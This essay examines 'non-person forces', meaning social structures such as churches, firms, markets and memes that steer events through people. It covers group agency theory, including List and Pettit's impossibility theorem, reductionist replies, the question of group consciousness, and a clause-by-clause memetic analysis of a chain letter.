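# Non-person forces: social structures that act through people

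## What a non-person force is

A non-person force is a social structure or body of ideas that works through people to steer events in a lasting direction. The celibacy of Roman Catholic priests is an example. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops in Rome, declared priests' marriages void. The Latin Church, the western and by far the largest branch of Catholicism, has since replaced its entire clergy, popes included, some thirty times, but with few exceptions it still ordains as priests only men who promise not to marry.

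The policy outlives its people because of how the church selects its clergy. Bishops ordain men who accept the rule. Popes choose bishops from among those men and also name the cardinals, who elect the next pope. A man who thinks the rule mistaken and wants a family usually never joins the clergy, or leaves before he has any rank in it. Repeal is still possible. In 2019 a synod of bishops on the Amazon region voted in favour of ordaining some married men for remote districts, and Pope Francis could have agreed, but his reply in early 2020 left the rule unchanged. The policy's long life also does not prove that anyone served it against his will, since most of the clergy in each generation may have thought it right. But the Eastern Catholic churches, which recognise the same pope and hold the same faith, ordain married men, so what a generation of Catholics thinks right about priests and marriage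 seems to depend heavily on the arrangement it grew up with.

The *substrate* of a non-person force is the medium whose activity realises the pattern. In this case, it is human minds and behaviour, together with the records and tools that people use, such as the code of canon law and a seminary's admission files. A *carrier* is a person whose mind or behaviour keeps the pattern going. The bishop who turns away a married applicant is a carrier, and so is the parishioner who would be shocked to hear of the priest's wedding. A carrier need not like the rule or ever have thought about it. Any single carrier can drop out without much effect, but if all of them stopped at once, the rule would no longer exist, even if the documents survived.

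The definition requires a "lasting direction" so that it does not cover all of culture. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that passes from mind to mind, points out that Chaucer could not hold a conversation with a modern Englishman. Yet an unbroken chain of some twenty generations links the two, and each generation could talk to the next. English therefore has a substrate and carriers, and it lasts longer than any of its speakers. But the changes in its vowels did not push events towards any particular state of affairs, so a language is at most a marginal case.

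Matt Prewitt (2019), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions more broadly. He includes families, friendships, the Spanish language and even values such as kindness, alongside governments, companies and churches, because people both get things from all of them and labour for them. The word "carrier" refers to people in that second role. In Prewitt's view, people work out what they value by taking part, and a dissenter who protests or goes to court helps make up the institution he is fighting. He argues that institutions go bad when they shut some or all people out of shaping them, so if he is right, being a carrier does not in itself harm a person.

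"Non-person force" is not a standard term, and it is not clearly associated with any author or school. Related fields have overlapping terms, including "group agent", "institution", "social fact", "meme" and "egregore", but each covers only some of the same phenomena.

### Three claims that usually arrive together

People who describe companies or religions as creatures with purposes of their own tend to make three claims at once, about agency, selection and consent. These claims are worth separating because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

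According to the claim about agency, such structures act, so the sentence "the company decided to close the plant" can be literally true and can explain the closure better than a list of what each director privately wanted. Which groups count as agents depends on the criteria for agency, and philosophers have proposed fairly exact ones.

The claim about selection is that social structures can take shape and grow by a process like the one that shapes organisms. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, argues that evolution will occur wherever there is heredity, variation and selection, with or without genes. Taking Children Seriously's *The Evolution of Culture* (2023) says that the winning variant changes its holder's behaviour so that younger people are more likely to pick up that variant than its rivals. The essay admits that critics attack this principle both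 as too obvious to be worth stating and as false. But the principle helps an inquirer know where to look when explaining, for example, the British public school (a private school, despite the name), which is one of the essay's subjects. A custom of such a school will last if boys who lived under it go on to impose it on younger boys, whether or not it did any of them good.

According to the claim about consent, such structures can escape control even where every arrangement needs the agreement of each person in it and everyone is free to leave. Ramsahoye imagines a future world of many separate communities, each with some protection against the others, and lists ways it could fail. In one, an expansionist culture or "invasive memetic replicator" breaks out of its home community and colonises all the rest, until the civilisation is nearly uniform. A replicator is anything whose copies are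 faithful enough to inherit its differences. Ramsahoye sets this after the arrival of human-level AI, but the mechanism would work without machines, and it could work through willing conversions, one person at a time. This is only a possibility, but it shows how a rule requiring each person's agreement could fail to prevent such an outcome.

A comment thread under Tamsin Leake's short utopian story *everything is okay* shows how easily people can overlook non-person forces. In the story, a benevolent AI looks after everyone. A reader asked what limits would apply to creating "descendants", which the reader took to include children, autonomous digital organisations and nation-states. Leake replied that for now there would be no new children, only copies of existing people, and the discussion did not return to organisations or states.

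Each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose two firms appoint an arbitration panel to settle a dispute. Because the panel votes on each issue separately, it may reach a ruling that none of its members would have given alone, so it is a fair candidate for an agent. But it then disbands and leaves no descendants, and both firms agreed in advance to accept the ruling. Blackmore notes that people sing millions of variants of tunes and pass on only a few, which looks like selection, but nobody supposes that a tune acts or that the public needs protection from it.

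Agreements that everyone consents to can lead to harm, even without copying or selection. Suppose forty crews fish the same bay. Each crew buys its boat, hires its hands and sells its catch by free agreement. Each gains by landing a little more than last year, and after some years the fish are gone, though no agent aimed at that.

Finding the idea of a corporate mind absurd is not an argument against the claims about selection and consent. Likewise, proof that a religion spread by selection would not show that the religion has aims.

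### Organisations, ideas and incentives

People have proposed quite different kinds of things as non-person forces. Some are organisations with decision procedures, such as firms, churches and states. Their offices, votes, minutes and signatures turn members' views into decisions that officers carry out. An outsider can usually find out where a decision came from, and can petition the organisation, sue it or sometimes have it dissolved. The claim that non-person forces have agency is most plausible for these organisations.

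A creed, an ideology or a code of honour exists in many minds and texts. It has no offices, and no vote can amend it. Writers on memes call such a body of ideas a memeplex, a set of memes that spread better together than apart. *Memetic Mythology for the End Times*, a booklet from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) on using stories in a crisis, describes memeplexes as competing for limited room. Many cannot sit comfortably in the same person or society, and some spread through fear or anger. The booklet also likens memes to prions, misfolded proteins that force other proteins into their own shape. That comparison goes too far, because people, unlike proteins, can ignore an idea, dispute it or repeat it in a form its last holder would not recognise.

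Another kind of non-person force is a pattern of incentives that nobody runs, such as an arms race, a price war or a feud. In a feud, each family retaliates because a family that lets an injury pass looks easy to attack, so the killing goes on even if every member of both families would rather it stopped. Each side continues because of what it stands to lose by acting differently, so a change in the stakes can end the pattern without changing anyone's mind about anything else. For the forty crews, a catch limit with a stiff fine would be enough. The claim about consent fits these patterns well, though they are poor candidates for agency.

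Most real cases combine organisations, ideals and incentives. Priestly celibacy is backed by an organisation, but also by an ideal of the priest as a man wholly given to God, which is older than the ruling of 1139. Incentives also support it. A priest who admits that he wants to marry risks his income, home and vocation, so open dissent is probably rarer than private dissent. A pope could quickly repeal the rule, but that would not make people give up the ideal. An argument about what the Church is as an organisation may affect neither the ideal nor the incentives.

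### From Hobbes to the forums

The comparison of a state to a living being is very old, and Thomas Hobbes gave it its best-known modern form. In *Leviathan* (1651) he calls the commonwealth an "artificial man", larger and stronger than the natural men who make it for their own protection. Sovereignty is its soul, the magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and civil war is its death. Hobbes argues that a crowd becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the consent of every member, and that the unity lies in the representative, not in the crowd. He therefore holds a version of the claim about agency, but his artificial man comes into being through consent. The worry that agreement might fail to restrain such a creature is nearly the reverse of his argument, because he wanted a sovereign whom the subjects could not easily call to account.

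Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, kept the idea of something outside the individual but dropped the giant body. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside the individual and have the power to constrain him. A social fact in this sense need not have aims. Durkheim observed that nothing obliges a Frenchman to speak French with his countrymen or to use the legal currency, yet he could hardly do otherwise. Two years later, in *Suicide*, he used statistics to show that the suicide rates of European countries stayed fairly steady from year to year, and that the differences between countries persisted. As with the clergy, the pattern stayed while the individuals changed, since different people died each year. Durkheim inferred a collective cause, but the figures don't establish one, because rates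 would also stay steady if similar numbers of people met with similar private misfortunes each year.

The claim about selection came later and drew on biology. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins proposed that cultural transmission resembles genetic transmission because it is mostly conservative but can give rise to evolution, though culture evolves much faster. His proposal offered an explanation of how a custom or belief could seem designed to spread itself when nobody had designed it.

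The word "egregore" came into English from French and goes back to a Greek word for "wakeful", according to LessWrong's *Egregores*. In Western esotericism it means a non-physical entity that arises from the shared thoughts and emotions of a distinct group. Members of LessWrong, the main discussion forum of the rationalist community, use the word without the supernatural meaning. Their entry defines an egregore as a collective of persons that seems to act as a being in its own right, and gives "America" and "Microsoft" as examples. An egregore does not need legal recognition or a clear list of members, because egregores are "programs that run on groups of people" and have some power to keep themselves going. This usage seems fairly recent. Of the sixteen posts listed under the entry, fourteen date from 2022 or later, and a few of the newest apply the word to groups that include AI systems.

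This definition is looser than Hobbes's or Durkheim's. It includes "Moloch", the name used in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* for destructive competition that nobody wants, which the entry treats as an egregore made up of all failures of coordination. The definition therefore covers both a company with a board and a payroll and a pattern of incentives that has neither. According to the entry, egregores also often act against the interests of individual people, including their own members, as predators or parasites do. Whether they do is a factual question that a definition cannot settle.

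The LessWrong entry is more careful about whether egregores have minds. It calls this unclear and notes that a human mind is itself a collective of neurons. This answers the objection that nothing with parts could be a mind, but it gives no reason to think that any particular crowd of people is one. The comparison is also uneven, because a neuron has no opinion of its brain, whereas an employee can come to dislike the company, persuade colleagues and vote to dissolve it.

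Individualists in social science would reject the idea of a non-person force because they hold that only people act. The economist Ludwig von Mises wrote that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. If a complete account of what each person believed, wanted and did explains the execution, there is nothing left for a non-person force to explain.

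## When a group of people counts as an agent

If an agent must have a body and experiences, Mises was right that only the hangman acts. Philosophers who believe in group agents use a less demanding definition, under which an agent is anything that has goals, forms some picture of its surroundings, and reliably acts on that picture to achieve those goals. This definition doesn't require a body or experiences, so a ministry of justice could meet it, depending on how it works.

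### The intentional stance

The less demanding notion owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. A player who takes the *physical stance* works from the machine's circuits and the laws of physics. This would succeed in principle, but the calculation is hopelessly long, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they notice that the machine isn't plugged in. A player who knows the program can take the *design stance* and assume that each part will do its job. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. A player could still suppose that the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out the best move for it. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and anything whose behaviour people can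 predict by taking it is an intentional system.

Dennett did not claim in that paper that the computer really has beliefs. Someone who doubts that it does can speak of stored information and goal settings instead and make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and a player can refuse to take the intentional stance at the risk of continuing to lose. Dennett later made the stronger claim that a thing is a believer in the full sense if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

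In *The intentional stance*, Dennett explains why the strategy works by comparing an ordinary human observer with a Martian who can track every particle but has no notion of belief. The human hears that a man is driving home with his boss for dinner, and predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it. The Martian has traced all the routes the car might have taken, and finds the human's success uncanny. The prediction works because the driver would have found another route if a road had been closed. Dennett writes that patterns of belief and desire impose themselves "with great vigor" and persist through such disturbances.

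People predict firms in the same way. A grocer who learns that a supermarket chain has bought the site next door expects the chain to undercut him, and he would expect the same even if all its directors were replaced.

The intentional stance can work too easily. Dennett allows that one can take it towards a thermostat, which closes its switch because it "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "thinks" the room is colder. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a unity condition to deal with such cases. A single mechanical account covers everything a thermostat does, so talk of wants adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many different ways and in response to many different cues, and no single chemical mechanism is common to all those episodes and only those. They belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. Before counting a group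 as an agent, then, one should ask whether some simpler mechanism would explain the same behaviour.

### What a group needs

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent must have representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on the representations to satisfy the motivations. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit adds that it must do this across varied circumstances. A sunflower follows the sun but can adjust to little else, so it is not an agent. A simple robot whose only goal is to set fallen bottles upright on a table could be one, because it registers each bottle's size and position and adjusts its movements to suit. It could still be an agent even if it failed in bad light or knocked a bottle to the floor, because an agent has to be reliable only under normal conditions.

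A group needs to do more than act together to count as an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger and form a chain into the water. They share a goal and a plan, and they save the child. But nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if they had had a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. To predict that, one would have to guess what helpful individuals might think up. A firm, church or club has procedures for making plans in new situations, and the procedures outlast any particular set of members.

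Members keep these procedures going by complying with them. Ant and bee colonies also behave like single agents, but they do so through fixed dispositions over which the insects have no discretion. Pettit holds that people contribute to a group agent only intentionally, aware at least roughly that they are playing a part in it. They need not do so voluntarily. A company can be an agent even if a worker joined because the alternative was starvation and resents every hour there.

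Members must also have a set of group aims and beliefs to comply with. Hobbes's simplest answer was a spokesperson who decides what the group wants and thinks. Pettit grants that this would work, but notes that one could describe the result as a single powerful man with many helpers. In most groups, members have to combine many opinions into a common view, which is surprisingly hard to do without contradiction.

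### The discursive dilemma

A majority vote may not serve as well as a single ruler, although Hobbes thought it would. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) shows why, with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if a valid contract was in place (p) and his conduct breached it (q), so liability amounts to "p and q". Suppose three judges vote as follows.

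| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown | yes | no | no |
| Clark | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. Different majorities support the first two findings, and only Adams belongs to both. The defendant would win if the judges voted only on liability, but he would lose if they voted only on the contract and the breach and drew the conclusion from those votes.

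In another of List and Pettit's cases, the group's decision departs further from its members' views. Employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Of three employees, one doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third cannot spare the money. Each condition gets two votes out of three, yet every employee opposes the sacrifice. If they reason from the majority view on each condition, the company will adopt a policy that all of its members reject.

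The same problem arises when conditions are joined by "or" instead of "and". In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court relied on inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, though a majority rejects each ground for it.

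A group can also run into the problem gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September, its members consider cutting other spending to pay for both. The earlier votes are already on record, and a majority may well oppose every such cut.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit went on to prove that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who form judgements on at least p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". It assumes that each person's own judgements are in good order. They are complete, so for every proposition the person accepts either it or its negation. They are consistent, so nobody accepts both. They are also deductively closed, so that anyone who accepts p and accepts q also accepts "p and q".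 An aggregation rule takes everybody's judgements and returns a set of judgements for the group. List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule must work for every possible combination of individual judgements that are in good order, however much the members disagree.
- *Anonymity*: the result must stay the same if members swap their judgements with one another, so that nobody's view has special weight.
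- *Systematicity*: if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must treat the two alike. Its verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

According to the theorem, no rule that meets all three conditions can always give the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

In the proof, anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of people who accept a proposition matters. On the court, two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure commits it to "p and q" as well, which contradicts the negation. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a proposition it has not accepted. For larger groups with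 an odd number of members, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, which keeps the counts equal. In an even group, half the members can accept "p and q" while the other half reject it. The group must then accept both "p and q" and its negation, which is a contradiction, or neither, which violates completeness.

A group can avoid this result only by giving something up. List and Pettit think that tolerating contradictions, or ignoring what one's own views imply, would leave a group with nothing to guide its actions. They regard the remaining options as workable:

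- Members can deliberate until their views line up on a single left-to-right scale, with the supporters of each proposition all on one side of its opponents. If their number is odd, the majority will then agree on every question with the member in the middle.
- They can let directors settle conflicts, subject to revolt by the shareholders.
- They can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, although people often disagree about which questions are the premises.
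- They can leave a question open unless a very large majority agrees, at the risk of getting nothing done.

List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most demanding of their conditions. A court that votes only on premises does not meet it, and this does not seem scandalous.

Pettit considers a straw vote the simplest remedy. Members vote on each question as it arises and check the result against earlier votes. If there is a clash, they discuss which vote to give up. Adams, Brown and Clark would have four consistent positions available. They could accept both p and q and find the defendant liable, or clear him after rejecting p, q or both. Each position contains at least one view that two of the three judges reject. So a group that answers every question and stays consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members do not.

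List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot in general be a function of the members' judgements on that same proposition. They still hold that the group's judgement depends on what the members contribute. But an outsider could not work out the court's ruling from the judges' votes on liability alone, and would also need to know their other votes and the procedure.

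### French on how a firm decides

Firms usually handle conflicts through standing procedures, which Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), called the corporation's internal decision structure. It consists of an organisation chart and recognition rules. The chart sets out who holds which post and who answers to whom. The rules, which are usually part of company policy, determine which decisions count as the corporation's own. If a clerk pays a supplier under those rules, the firm has acted, but if she steals from the till, only she has.

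French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. Suppose one director votes for such a move to please the chairman, another to earn a bonus, and a third because he misread the papers. None votes for it because it will raise the price of uranium. On French's account, the firm could still have joined for that reason if its policy was to seek higher prices and the board adopted the plan under that policy.

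Pettit regards French's structure as broadly what he and List mean by the organisation of a group. The two accounts complement each other, since French describes how individual acts become a firm's acts, and the theorem shows why the rules for this cannot simply follow what most members think. But French's rules determine only what counts as the firm's act. A firm with an excellent organisation chart could still change its purpose every week, which would make it a poor agent on List and Pettit's conditions.

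### Five cases

We can test whether a particular structure meets these conditions by asking whether it corrects course when something disturbs it, survives the replacement of its members, and weighs alternatives.

| | Corrects course | Survives replacement | Weighs alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | yes | yes | yes, through managers and a board |
| State | yes, though ministries may conflict | yes | yes, through cabinet, legislature and courts |
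| Market | yes, through prices | yes | no, only the traders do |
| Mob | within one episode | for a few hours | hardly |
| Arms race | often | yes | no, only the rival states do |

A firm that loses a supplier to a fire looks for another, and its managers compare the bids. The firm can continue even if its whole staff turns over within a few decades. States also pursue goals even as their staff changes, on a larger scale. In December 2006 Britain made the last payment on a loan it had negotiated with the United States in 1945. A state is usually less unified than a firm, since one ministry may subsidise tobacco farmers while another pays for campaigns against smoking.

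Like the rescuers on the beach, a mob chasing a man has no procedure for deciding what it would do if he got away. It can still look purposeful, because some of the crowd will run round to the other end if he turns into an alley, and the chase can continue as people drop out and join in. A crowd that takes orders from recognised leaders is already becoming something more organised.

When frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee, people drink less of it and farmers elsewhere plant more, though few of them may know about the frost. The coffee market has also outlived all of its early traders. But each trader compares prices for himself, and nobody weighs options on behalf of the market. A single mechanism, the response of buyers and sellers to price, accounts for most of the adjustment. By the unity condition, the market is therefore more like the thermostat than the animal.

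An arms race can seem to find its way around obstacles. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships in 1922, the powers that signed it began to compete in large cruisers. We can predict this shift from each navy's wish to keep up with its rivals, so saying that the race itself "wanted" to continue adds nothing.

Self-correction and survival are weak evidence that a group is an agent, because markets and arms races show both without being agents. In firms and states, people also compare options on the group's behalf and act on the result, even when they would have chosen something else themselves. The Catholic Church did this when it considered an exception to priestly celibacy and kept the rule. The ideal of the celibate priest has no procedure for considering exceptions, so if ideas behave as though they had aims, that needs a different explanation.

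### The individualist reduction

In *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and a sequel about institutions, Kirk Ludwig defends a much more careful version of Mises's view. He begins with the grammar of sentences like "The neighbours lifted the car", which can mean that each lifted it alone or that they lifted it together. In the second case, Ludwig argues, there was one event and every neighbour was an agent of it. The sentence does not require the group to be an additional agent. The neighbours act with a shared intention because each intends that they lift the car according to a plan they have in common.

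"The company signed the lease" is a harder case, because it seems to name a single agent, yet most people in the company may never have heard of the lease. Ludwig explains it through roles. People accept that a certain officer may sign for the company, so when she signs, her act counts as the company's. He calls this proxy agency. His account also allows for changes in membership, because the members of a court are whoever holds the relevant posts at the time. "The court has changed its mind since 1950" therefore describes different people at different dates.

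The impossibility theorem rules out the view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Ludwig's reduction is less crude, and the theorem does not refute it. The judges' votes and the rule for combining them fully explain the court's ruling. Sometimes the members' private reasons matter too. Suppose the court votes only on the premises. Brown believes the contract was valid but votes that it was not, foreseeing that the defendant would otherwise lose. The court then finds that there was no valid contract, although Adams and Brown both think there was, and the defendant wins, as Brown and Clark think he should. Someone who treats the court as an agent with a sincere opinion about the contract will misunderstand the case.

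*Accounting for groups* supports the reductionist side with data on how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgements. The board's practice violated each of List and Pettit's axioms, in ways that the behaviour of individual members readily explained. The paper concludes that a group which looks like an irreducible agent may prove reducible when its deliberations are examined closely. A single board cannot show how common this is, but it does show that List and Pettit's axioms may describe real committees badly.

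Defenders of group agents have a stronger case on prediction. An explanation based on Brown's tactics stops working when Brown retires, but the intentional stance towards an organisation often still works, because procedures and records constrain whoever comes next. Pettit stresses that a group agent is disposed to update its attitudes in a way that survives changes of personnel. The grocer cannot list the beliefs of the supermarket's directors, but he doesn't need to know them to predict what the supermarket will do.

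In *Material Parts in Social Structures*, Elder-Vass (2017) objects that both sides of this debate leave out the equipment. He draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on an American warship before satellite positioning took over. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, others collected and passed on the results, and others plotted them on a chart. Quite possibly no sailor could have done the whole job alone, and even together they could not have done it without the instruments and the chart. Elder-Vass concludes that the power to fix the ship's position belongs to the organised whole. He means nothing mysterious by this. A loudspeaker can turn an electrical signal into vibrations and a heap of its parts cannot, yet engineers can explain exactly how the assembled parts do it.

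This is a good objection to the idea that a list of what each person believed, wanted and did explains everything, because the list omits the chart. But Ludwig could accept it, since a whole can have powers its parts lack and still have no intentions. He and the defenders of group agents still disagree about whether "the company intended to close the plant" is literally true or shorthand for a long story about people in roles. Either way, the company's procedures can keep pushing events in one direction for decades.

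### Agents made of agents

List, Pettit and Ludwig mostly start from individuals and ask how a group's views or acts arise from theirs. But groups also influence those individual views and acts. The Catholic Church, for example, chooses its clergy and so helps determine the opinions its synods later collect. A group that chooses its members may therefore never face the full range of disagreement that the theorem's universal domain condition allows for.

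Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, wants a mathematical theory that covers both directions. In Filan's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he defines agents as systems that can be described briefly and efficiently using the intentional stance. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. By this standard, a corporation, its departments and its employees can all be agents at the same time, a pattern Kulveit calls hierarchical agency.

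He points out that game theory works well for agents on one level, such as two people or two countries, but he knows of nothing as good for relations between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up. His main example is a cult. The members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants, so comparing preferences alone would reveal no conflict. Yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the cult. In a family that works well, by contrast, each person is better able to act because they belong to it.

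Several existing theories partly describe how a group of people can be an agent. Social choice theory, which includes List and Pettit's theorem, models how members influence the group, but its output is typically something like a contract, not another agent. Cartesian frames, a formalism for separating an agent from its environment, does not include goals, so it cannot express the idea that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions, but their traders can only make bids, whereas people in organisations also advise one another and make side deals.

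In a LessWrong post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit says the missing theory should use the same kind of mathematical object for the whole and its parts, allow them to have different beliefs, and let each have goals about the other. He hopes to start from active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, but he does not claim to have the theory he wants. AI is part of his motive. He told Filan that corporations could move more and more of their thinking from people to machines and remain agents, and that people would then lose the bargaining power they have because corporations need their brains.

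One reviewer of the post agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but was not convinced that hierarchy is the right way to frame the question. The reviewer offered a toy model in which a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences makes it the one best choice. Two agents who each choose at random can pass this test individually, since each might be trying to outguess the other, but the pair fails when treated as a single agent. If both make definite choices, the pair passes too. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic, but it replaces a judgement about which description is useful with a checkable condition.

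Another commenter thought that a theory of agents within agents describes even a single human mind poorly. If so, the theory couldn't be applied to conflict between a person's own desires, one of Kulveit's favourite applications. Others questioned the requirement that agents at every level be the same kind of object. One wrote that mobs, corporations and countries are "a bit less agenty" than people, and that they form, dissolve and change all the time. Another warned that physical systems can behave quite differently on large and small scales. These doubts seem well founded. A firm can merge with a rival or split in two, but an employee can't, so a theory that treats both as the same kind of thing may miss what is distinctive about firms.

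### Whether a group agent is a person

Something can be an agent without being a person, like Pettit's robot. List and Pettit hold that an agent becomes a person when it can take part in a system of obligations, so that others can hold it to norms. Pettit explains this through commitments. Someone who merely reports an intention has two excuses if she fails to act on it: she misread her own mind, or she changed it. If she promises to act, she gives up both excuses. A group's authorised voice settles what the group thinks rather than reporting what it already thought, so the group can never claim that its mind was misread. The group can also rule out a change of mind, since its members know what it would lose if others stopped trusting its word.

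Firms make promises of this kind whenever they sign contracts, and courts hold them to account for breaking those promises. Pettit follows Hobbes in calling any agent that can make such promises a person. He separates this sense of the word from moral status, so a firm can be a person and still have no claim on anyone's compassion. French had gone further in 1979, arguing that corporations could be full moral persons with rights as well as duties.

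If List and Pettit are right, firms and states are "non-person forces" only in the sense that they are not human beings. A company is still answerable, since a customer can sue it. Markets and arms races are not human beings and are not answerable either, because they have no way to make a promise.

Many people would say that a person must also be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), argues that materialists, who hold that everything is physical, should take seriously the idea that a country has experiences. Materialists usually think that consciousness comes from the right kind of complex organisation, with or without a human body. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent aliens whose thinking takes place in detachable limbs that communicate by light signals, and others whose heads contain insect colonies instead of neurons.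 If these creatures behaved as intelligently as people do, it would seem arbitrary to deny them consciousness because their parts are scattered or alive. The parts of the United States are scattered people who exchange huge amounts of information, and the country as a whole monitors itself and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on materialism being true, so a reader who finds it absurd can treat it as a reason to doubt materialism. Materialists can reply that the aliens talk and reason as individuals do, whereas the country's behaviour is much cruder.

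List (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?*, tentatively argues for the opposite conclusion, that corporations and states are agents but have no experiences. He relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole in processing information. The parts of a brain are tightly connected, but the members of a group exchange far less information with one another than passes within each of their brains. On this theory, then, the members are conscious and the group is not. This is weak support because the theory is highly contested. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. But the difference in how tightly brains and groups are connected would matter on many other theories of consciousness too.

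On List's view, the label "non-person" fits a corporation in the sense that matters most for its moral status. A corporation can have duties, and others can blame it, but it has no feelings that would entitle it to protection for its own sake, so any rights it has must rest on what they do for people. If Schwitzgebel's conclusion is correct, the label could mislead more seriously, because the break-up of a country might then harm a conscious being as well as its citizens.

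## Ideas that behave as if they had aims

A creed can seem designed to spread, even though it isn't an agent in the way a firm or a state can be. Memeticists, who study culture as a population of memes, explain this by asking which ideas people copy most, whether or not the copying benefits anyone.

### The meme's-eye view

Dawkins counted ideas as memes, along with tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots or building arches. People acquire memes by imitation, which for him included hearing a lecture or reading an article. Copies differ because people mishear, forget, shorten and improve what they pass on. Memes also compete for memory and attention, since a tune that fills someone's head keeps other tunes out. In Dawkins's account, a successful replicator lasts long enough to be copied, is copied many times, and changes little over several rounds of copying.

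Suppose two versions of a joke reach a school, one short enough to retell from memory and one that needs a long set-up. By the end of term most pupils know only the short one. Saying that the short joke "wants" to spread means only that pupils who heard it retold it more often, so more copies of it remain. Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme*, calls memes selfish in the same sense as genes, which have no feelings or plans either. On her account a meme can help its carriers, harm them or make no difference, and being useful is just one way for it to survive. She traces the main differences between memetics and other theories of cultural evolution to this point.

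Which variants survive still depends on what people like. Dennett points out that a practice can flourish because it seems to benefit people, whether or not it does. People tend to keep what feels good, but something can feel good without benefiting them, as sweet foods can. *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (Dennett, 1990) defends the stronger claim that ideas are literally replicators, since evolution, defined abstractly, does not require genes.

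Blackmore, in *The meme's eye view*, argues that nobody needs to prove that memes exist, because a meme is by definition whatever people imitate. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, objects that replication means making perfect copies, and that imitation doesn't show that people do this.

### A chain letter, clause by clause

Suppose someone receives this letter:

> This letter has been round the world nine times. Make five copies and send them to friends within four days. Do not send money. A clerk in Leeds posted his copies and won £40,000 within a week. A man in Dover threw the letter away and lost his job. Do not break the chain.

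The letter spreads mainly because it tells readers to make five copies. If each obedient reader sends *n* copies and a fraction *p* of recipients obey, the number of new letters is multiplied by *np* each round, and the letter dies out if *np* stays below 1. With five copies, more than one recipient in five must obey for the letter to spread. Requiring twenty copies would lower that threshold to one in twenty, but it would put many more people off.

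The deadline matters because people who put a letter aside usually forget it. It also shortens each round, so this version can spread faster than an equally persuasive one that allows a month. The line about money removes a reason for suspicion and keeps the letter from breaking laws against pyramid schemes.

The clerk's winnings appeal to hope and the lost job to fear, so together they may persuade readers who would ignore either story alone. Both stories could be true. Among thousands of people who post their copies, a few will have good luck soon afterwards and a reason to add it to the letter, while those to whom nothing happened have no story to add. The opening claim must have been false in the first copy, but it makes the letter seem too well established to ignore.

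These clauses form a small memeplex. The threat gives people a reason to obey the instruction to copy, and without that instruction it would frighten them but produce no copies. Blackmore (1997) describes self-copying sentences that readers of Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American* sent him, ranging from "Copy me!" to versions with threats attached. In Dawkins's religious example, the ideas of hellfire and God reinforce each other, so each may last longer when the other is present.

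Real chain letters change as people copy them. In 2003 Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma published a family tree of 33 versions of a luck letter that people had retyped and photocopied between 1980 and 1995. The versions differed in names, sums of money and whole sentences, much as related genes differ. The tree is good evidence that the versions descended, with changes, from earlier ones, but it can't show which clauses led people to copy the letter more.

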